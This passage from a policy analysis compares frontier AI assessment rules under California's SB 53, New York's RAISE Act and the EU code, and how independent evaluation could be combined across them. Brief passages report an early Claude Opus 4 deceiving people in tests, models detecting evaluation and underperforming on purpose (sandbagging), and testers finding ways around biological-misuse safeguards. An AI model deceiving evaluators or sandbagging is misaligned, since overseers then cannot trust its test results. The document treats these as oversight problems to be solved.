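SB 53 should make such delays rarer, because a developer must publish its summary by the day of release and can't decide for itself what counts as a frontier model. There may still be a loophole, because the law doesn't count giving a model to outsiders as deployment if the main purpose is for them to help develop or evaluate it. A company might argue that this exception covers a public "experimental" version, although the argument would be weak if millions of people were using it for ordinary work.

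Companies have also weakened their promises as their models became more capable. Eight days before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that the company no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause that allows it to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause if it could not show that its safeguards were adequate, arguing that pausing while others continued might not make the world safer.

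A company should be able to correct its first thresholds as it learns more, since they were partly guesses. But a change that permits a model's release deserves much more suspicion if the company makes it after seeing the model's results than if it had made it a year earlier. Anthropic's security change looks bad by this test, even if protecting a model from a determined employee is difficult.

SB 53 would not have prevented that change. A developer that materially alters its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. It could therefore weaken a standard, release a model the following week and publish its reasons after the release. Requiring changes to take effect only for the next model would prevent this.

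Enforcing a company's own promises may also encourage vaguer ones. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 with a programming model called GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as a high cyber risk, and the group said the company's framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting on its own harmful aims. OpenAI replied that those safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods, and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. Whoever is right, a company's lawyers could conclude that a framework with few specific commitments is safest.

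### What outside evaluators add

According to the Future of Life Institute's (2025) summary, the EU code requires independent external evaluators unless the company has already shown that a similar model is safe or can't find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts. The second exception could matter a lot, because few organisations have both the expertise and the secure facilities. A company that offers poor access or little time may find it easier to report that no suitable evaluator was available.

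Outsiders have sometimes caught problems that a developer missed. *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how government testers examined ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a web browser and carry out tasks. The American team found two new security flaws, which OpenAI fixed within one business day. The British team reported more than a dozen ways around the safeguards against biological misuse. This is strong evidence that a second check can be worthwhile, since the testers ran their own tests and the company changed the product. It doesn't show what share of OpenAI's missed flaws the testers found, because nobody knows how many remain.

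Apollo Research tests whether models deceive their users or developers. According to Anthropic's system card, Apollo advised against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4 because the model deceived people so often in the tests. Anthropic released a later version after further training. The company had also found problems with the early version on its own, so Apollo's advice may have reinforced a decision that Anthropic would have made anyway.

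In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra with their safeguards turned off. Both models broke into its most difficult simulated company network without human help in every run that finished (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, 2026). A real, alert company would be harder to attack, because the simulated network had no active defenders and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start. The institute still thought the results supported OpenAI's Critical rating.

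The institute ran its own test instead of reviewing OpenAI's, so its agreement with OpenAI's rating is stronger evidence than an auditor's agreement based on the company's file. But it published the results after GPT-6.2 Astra was already in use, and it has no power to stop a release. The tests make the rating more credible, but they don't show that OpenAI did anything differently because of them.

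Anthropic and OpenAI have begun letting some outside evaluators work in-house. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says six METR staff have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each evaluator works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

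| | METR at Anthropic | Four evaluators at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's, for six people | Within a scope agreed for each evaluator |
| Control over publication | No company veto | Evaluators publish independently |
| What the company may remove | Narrow redactions | Confidential information |
| Delay | No general right announced | OpenAI may request one |

An evaluator inside the company could see drafts, failed tests and staff disagreements, which are missing from nearly all the research on impact assessments. It could record, for example, that a safety team wanted another month and got a week. But it may also become friendly with the people it evaluates, or avoid criticism for fear of losing access. OpenAI's use of four organisations slightly reduces the risk that they will hold back criticism, since one could leave without ending the arrangement.

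METR works with both companies, which makes comparison easier, but it could also miss the same risk at both if its methods are flawed. It has also published a template for the kind of framework that companies must follow. If a company adopted the template and METR later reviewed the result, METR would partly be reviewing its own work.

The EU code gives some independent evaluators stronger protection when they test a model after its release. They get free access, including to a version with the fewest safeguards. If they follow the rules, the company may not retaliate against them and normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. By then, a warning can lead to a fix or a recall but can't prevent the launch.

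The Accord's auditors have no comparable public terms yet. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors and sees a giant loophole in the deal. She runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments, which would gain business if auditors had to be accredited. Her question is still a good one, because each company will choose its own auditor, as polluting plants in Gujarat did before the trial.

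In a 2026 comment, the Institute for Security and Technology raises a related problem with a federal framework that OpenAI has proposed. It argues that the framework's duties have to be carried out in sequence, although the plan presents them as a list, and that requirements such as third-party audits depend on earlier steps the plan does not mention. For example, an audit of weapon risks means little until there is agreement on which tests count and what result is too dangerous.

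### Enforcement so far

There has been little enforcement so far, and no company seems to have paid a fine for a poor frontier assessment. New York's law is not yet in force. California's has applied for less than a year, and only the state's attorney general can sue under it. The Midas Project's complaint could have been the first test of whether a company must follow its framework as an outsider would read it, but the attorney general doesn't have to act on a campaign group's accusation.

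The Commission has had stronger powers since 2 August 2026. It can demand information and access to a model, and can order a recall, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Signing the code should make compliance easier to prove, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, expects signatories to have less administrative work and more legal certainty. But under the code's own terms, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Meta, which declined to sign, still has to meet the AI Act's requirements in some other way.

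To use these powers well, the AI Office will need specialists who can repeat a company's tests or at least spot a weak one. The experts who led the drafting recommended 100 staff for its safety unit and pointed out that Britain's institute had recruited leading researchers by paying far more than governments usually do. A smaller or less expert office could check that a report arrived before release and had all the required headings, but it would have trouble telling whether the model was safe.

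From January 2027, California must publish a yearly summary of the serious incidents that developers report, and New York must do the same from January 2028. These summaries could show that harmful incidents are becoming more common. But they will be anonymous and will combine several companies' incidents, so researchers would need access to the confidential reports to match an incident to the assessment that failed to predict it.

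## What the evidence implies for adding frontier assessments to existing law

No study has compared AI models that faced one legally required assessment with models that faced two, so lawmakers have to rely on evidence from assessments of mines, roads and databases. The findings about incentives probably apply best to AI, because mining companies and AI developers both have reasons to choose a lenient auditor or stay below a regulatory threshold. Figures such as the share of projects that changed depend too much on particular courts, officials and industries to apply as well.

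### What carries over

In frontier assessments, as in most of the older systems, the developer writes the report, holds the data and gains from a reassuring answer. Its information advantage over outsiders is even larger than a mining company's. Satellite images can show that a mine cleared forest before it had permission, but outsiders have no comparable way to see how an unreleased model behaved in tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) finds that outside assessors usually cannot see a company's internal decisions or the AI systems it uses only internally.

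The Gujarat finding about auditors should apply strongly to frontier assessments, because even evaluators paid by a charity need the developer's permission to test its next model.

The Danish finding about vague promises probably applies to frontier AI assessments too. According to Brundage and colleagues, AI companies often describe the effectiveness of their safeguards too vaguely for anyone to verify. A second assessor can do little to check a promise of "robust protections", just as nobody could check whether a road had protected "wildlife".

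### Where frontier models differ

The EU code's drafters expected it to cover only about 5 to 15 companies. So small a number strengthens the case for a close second check, because a government could place evaluators inside every company, which it could never do for thousands of quarries. It also makes several parallel reports harder to justify, since the same few companies would send much the same material to each authority.

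After release, a developer can retrain a model, connect it to new tools or give it more computing power per task. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks. This strengthens the case for reassessing a model later, but not for writing two reports on the same day. Because the developer can still change the model, a late warning is also more useful than it would be for a motorway, at least when the developer hosts the model itself.

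Rare and severe harms strengthen the case for overlap, because with enough at stake even a near-copy of the first assessment can be worth paying for. Suppose a first assessment misses a serious flaw in one release out of 100, each missed flaw has a 1% chance of causing a $100 billion disaster, and the company acts on half of the flaws reported to it. A near-copy that catches 10% of the missed flaws would prevent an average of $500,000 in damage per release, and an independent assessment that catches 60% would prevent $3 million. This calculation is hard to apply in practice because nobody knows the real probabilities.

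Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. A model may also detect that it is being tested and underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. If every assessor uses similar tests, all of them could miss the same ability. This is a reason to use a different method, such as retraining the model to bring out what it can do, rather than repeat a standard test.

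Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialist non-profits and government institutes have only a few hundred full-time staff who work on frontier safety evaluations. This shortage weakens the case for having each regime commission its own tests. Suppose ten companies each make six major releases a year, and every release must be tested for the EU code's four listed risks. If five people spend four weeks on each risk, testing every release once would take about 104 full-time staff. Three regimes with separate tests would need about 313, which could be nearly everyone available.

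Taken together, these differences support more independent testing, but not more reports based on the same tests.

### Five ways to combine the laws

#### Separate assessments

Lawmakers could keep a complete assessment for each regime. In a September letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and allies including Consumer Reports asked Congress to preserve states' right to add rules to a federal minimum. Their best argument is that a company would still answer to California or New York if a federal regulator became weak or friendly to the industry. The recent cutbacks to NEPA show that a government can quickly weaken an assessment law.

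The main objection is that three reports built on the same mistaken test give a false impression of agreement. Lawyers also complain about the burden, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* describes New York's law as another unique state standard in a fragmented patchwork. The burden seems the smaller problem because the two states' reports are nearly identical.

ARI's argument supports keeping separate enforcers more than it supports requiring separate paperwork. ARI also asks for government-set standards and mandatory independent audits, which would change more than requiring a company to file a third copy of its report.

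#### A shared file with separate judgements

A company could instead keep one file of facts and let each authority draw its own conclusions. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* supports part of this approach. It encourages companies to share evaluation methods and says they need not repeat assessments that are still appropriate. METR's template shows that one framework document can serve both the EU and California, although METR did not present it as a proposal for joint regulation.

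A shared file saves scarce specialists' time and keeps descriptions consistent when a model changes. But it spreads omissions, such as a failed test the developer leaves out, so it needs at least some results that the developer did not produce.

Confidentiality is a practical obstacle to sharing a developer's file between authorities. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lets the state's new oversight office pass incident reports and summaries of internal risks to other governments. California's law expressly provides for passing on incident and whistleblower reports, but not those summaries. Until California and the EU have clear permission to share the file, the developer may have to send it to each authority itself.

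#### Recognising another regime's assessment

One authority could accept compliance with another's rules as compliance with its own. OpenAI favours this direction, and Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law. What to Know About SB53* quotes the company as welcoming a "critical path toward harmonization with the federal government". The case for such recognition is strong when two rules require the same facts, since the second report takes staff time and adds no information.

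California currently lets companies follow a federal standard in place of its own only for incident reporting, but *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) has two safeguards that a wider scheme could copy. The state may recognise only federal standards that are at least substantially equivalent to its own, and must withdraw recognition if they no longer are. A company that chooses the federal route and then breaks the federal rule also breaks California law, so the state can still enforce the requirement.

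Aligning one law with another can weaken it, as happened in New York, and the danger is that the weaker regime becomes the only one. As passed in 2025, New York's RAISE Act would have required companies to avoid releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks, according to ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025). The amended Act follows California's more closely and has no such requirement. Ziosi points out in *Trust but Verify* (2026) that California's choices may matter far beyond the state. An easy equivalence test there could therefore lower standards elsewhere.

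Recognition therefore suits incident forms and model descriptions better than judgements about whether a model is safe. "Equivalent" has a fairly clear meaning for reporting deadlines but is much harder to apply to different tests of whether a model could help make a weapon.

#### A power to approve releases

Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release, based on work by independent verification organisations. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with the SAFE AI Act, a draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy that would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The older evidence offers a good reason to require approval, since the clearest product changes came when a regulator or large customer could demand them.

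But the power to refuse approval is not enough. Indian officials almost never refused a mine, and Brazilian officials licensed destructive dams against their specialists' advice. All three bills before Congress would put the new regulator in the Commerce Department, which also promotes American business. This conflict is uncomfortably close to that of a government that both promotes and licenses a dam. An approval power would be more credible if the regulator had to publish its evaluators' recommendation and explain any decision to overrule it.

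Most of the SAFE AI Act would not apply for 18 months, so its standards could be outdated by the time they took effect. An approval office with too few specialists could also delay safe models or approve every model it received. The evidence supports giving someone the power to stop a release, but it does not show that this office would use that power well.

#### Liability and incident reporting

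A government could also rely less on predictions and make companies pay for harm. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Liability gives companies a reason to look for risks that no template lists, including ones the regulator doesn't know about.

Liability could improve the assessments too. If companies had to buy insurance, the insurer might choose and pay the evaluator. Brundage and colleagues suggest this as one possible funding model because an insurer loses money when it underestimates a risk. Like the Gujarat reform, this would take the choice of auditor away from the company. But insurers have little past data for pricing a rare catastrophe.

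Liability works poorly for the worst harms. If an accident costs $100 billion and the company can pay only $20 billion, the company bears at most a fifth of the loss. Compensation also comes too late for people who died. If companies report near misses, incident reports can reveal smaller failures before a catastrophe, but they cannot replace testing before the first serious accident.

On this evidence, the most promising combination is a shared file for facts, one or more independent tests for the most dangerous abilities, and an authority that can delay or restrict a release. Liability and incident reports would help catch what the tests missed. Nobody has tried the whole combination, so the evidence does not prove that it would work. But its parts address known causes of failure that another self-written report would mostly leave in place.

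### Drafting choices that follow

Thresholds need the most care where a company can adjust its plans to avoid them. California already counts the revenue of affiliated companies together, so a developer can't avoid the threshold by splitting itself into small subsidiaries, as Indian companies split their leases. It also counts the computing power used in both the original training run and later training. But it doesn't count the extra computing power that can make a finished model more capable when someone uses it.

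New York's revenue threshold leaves a different gap. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendment defines large developers by revenue instead of computing power. A start-up with $10 billion from investors and almost no sales could therefore train a leading model without facing the heavier duties. A better rule would cover a developer that passes either a revenue or a spending threshold, and let a regulator add a model with dangerous abilities even if its developer falls below both.

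Updates need a similar rule. Both states require a new report for a "substantially modified" model, but the developer decides what counts as substantial. It could release five small updates that together amount to a large one. Lawmakers could prevent this by measuring change from the last fully assessed version instead of from the previous update.

The EU code lets a company reuse some of one model's safety assessment for another. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, gives the example of a company training three models called Opus, Sonnet and Haiku at once. If the company shows that Opus is safe and applies similar safeguards to Sonnet, it can avoid repeating much of the work. That seems reasonable when the second model is weaker. But the first model's assessment need not have involved outside evaluators, so a company could go through several releases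 without an outside test. A law could require a new independent test after a fixed number of such exemptions.

Paying evaluators through a common fund would make them less dependent on individual developers. New York has part of such a mechanism, because large developers must share the cost of running its oversight office. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that California's law has no such charge. It also reports that an earlier amendment to the New York bill removed a duty to hire third-party auditors. Legislators could combine the levy with third-party audits by letting the office choose the evaluators and pay them from the levy.

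Assigning evaluators at random, as in Gujarat, would be difficult with so few qualified organisations. An office could instead rotate evaluators among companies and have a second organisation repeat a sample of the tests. Brundage and colleagues do not recommend a payment model because evidence on the alternatives is limited. Many of them work for organisations that evaluate AI, so their call for more auditing deserves some caution. However, their concern about auditors who compete for the audited company's business fits the Gujarat results.

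A deadline on release day is too late for an outsider to influence the design. The EU code treats 20 business days as enough time for most evaluations, so a law could require companies to give evaluators a near-final model and its test plan at least that long before release. Earlier, lighter tests during training would still be necessary, since a company may resist a major redesign once it has announced a launch. The code also lets a company submit its full report up to 15 business days after release if the company supplies an interim report and the AI Office thinks it is acting in good faith. Lawmakers should be wary of extending that exception to the tests themselves.

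Each promised safeguard should have a named person responsible, a date and a test that it could fail. For example, a company could replace a promise to "monitor misuse" with a commitment that its head of security will test a filter against 500 new attacks every month and restrict access if more than five succeed. An assessment should also expire when its assumptions no longer hold. The EU code already calls for companies to state such conditions and to estimate when their models will reach the next risk level. Regulators could compare those estimates with what happened and give less credit to a company whose models repeatedly developed dangerous abilities earlier than it had estimated.

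### One release under three sets of rules

Suppose a company with $2 billion in yearly revenue plans to release a model in California, New York and the EU in March 2027. It trained the model with 3 × 10^26 calculations and has signed the EU code. Under the company's framework, the model needs stronger safeguards if it can complete 40% of a set of tasks related to biological weapons. The company's own testers get it to complete 25%.

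Suppose an independent team with better tools then gets the model to complete 45%. The company should add the safeguards and test again before release. Two more reports of the 25% figure would not have changed the company's decision.

The company could share much of the rest of the work:

| Item | Who needs it | What to share or check again |
|---|---|---|
| Release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions | Both states; much of it also helps the EU | Share one description |
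| Framework for managing risks | All three | Share the text, with any extra EU requirements added |
| Tests of dangerous abilities | All three | Share the raw results, but repeat the most important tests independently |
| Tests of safeguards | All three | Have an independent team try different attacks |
| Whether the remaining risk is acceptable | The company decides; the AI Office receives its full reasons | Share the facts, but have the authority reach its own view |
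| Risks from internal use | Both states, with related information for the EU | Share a summary, but let outsiders inspect the internal systems |
| Facts about an incident | All three, under different definitions | Share one timeline and check each law's reporting rules |

Deadlines are fairly easy to align. Both states normally expect summaries of internal risks every three months, while the EU code generally requires an updated report on a company's most capable models every six months. A company could update one file each quarter and use every second update for the EU. Both states allow other schedules, though New York's office must agree to the change.

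A single incident form would need more care because the three jurisdictions define incidents differently. Suppose hackers steal a model, but nobody has yet been hurt. The EU code treats the theft as a serious cybersecurity breach and requires a report within five days. California and New York count theft as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. If the shared form used the states' definition, the theft could go unreported until someone used the model to cause harm. Using the broadest definition would give all three authorities an earlier warning.

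In June, the company connects the model to software that can order laboratory supplies. This could make the model's biological knowledge more dangerous, even without retraining. If the change is material, the EU code requires a new full assessment before customers get the tool. The states require a new report only if the company considers the model substantially modified. The independent team should repeat the biological tests with the ordering tool connected, because its March result of 45% was for the model without the tool.
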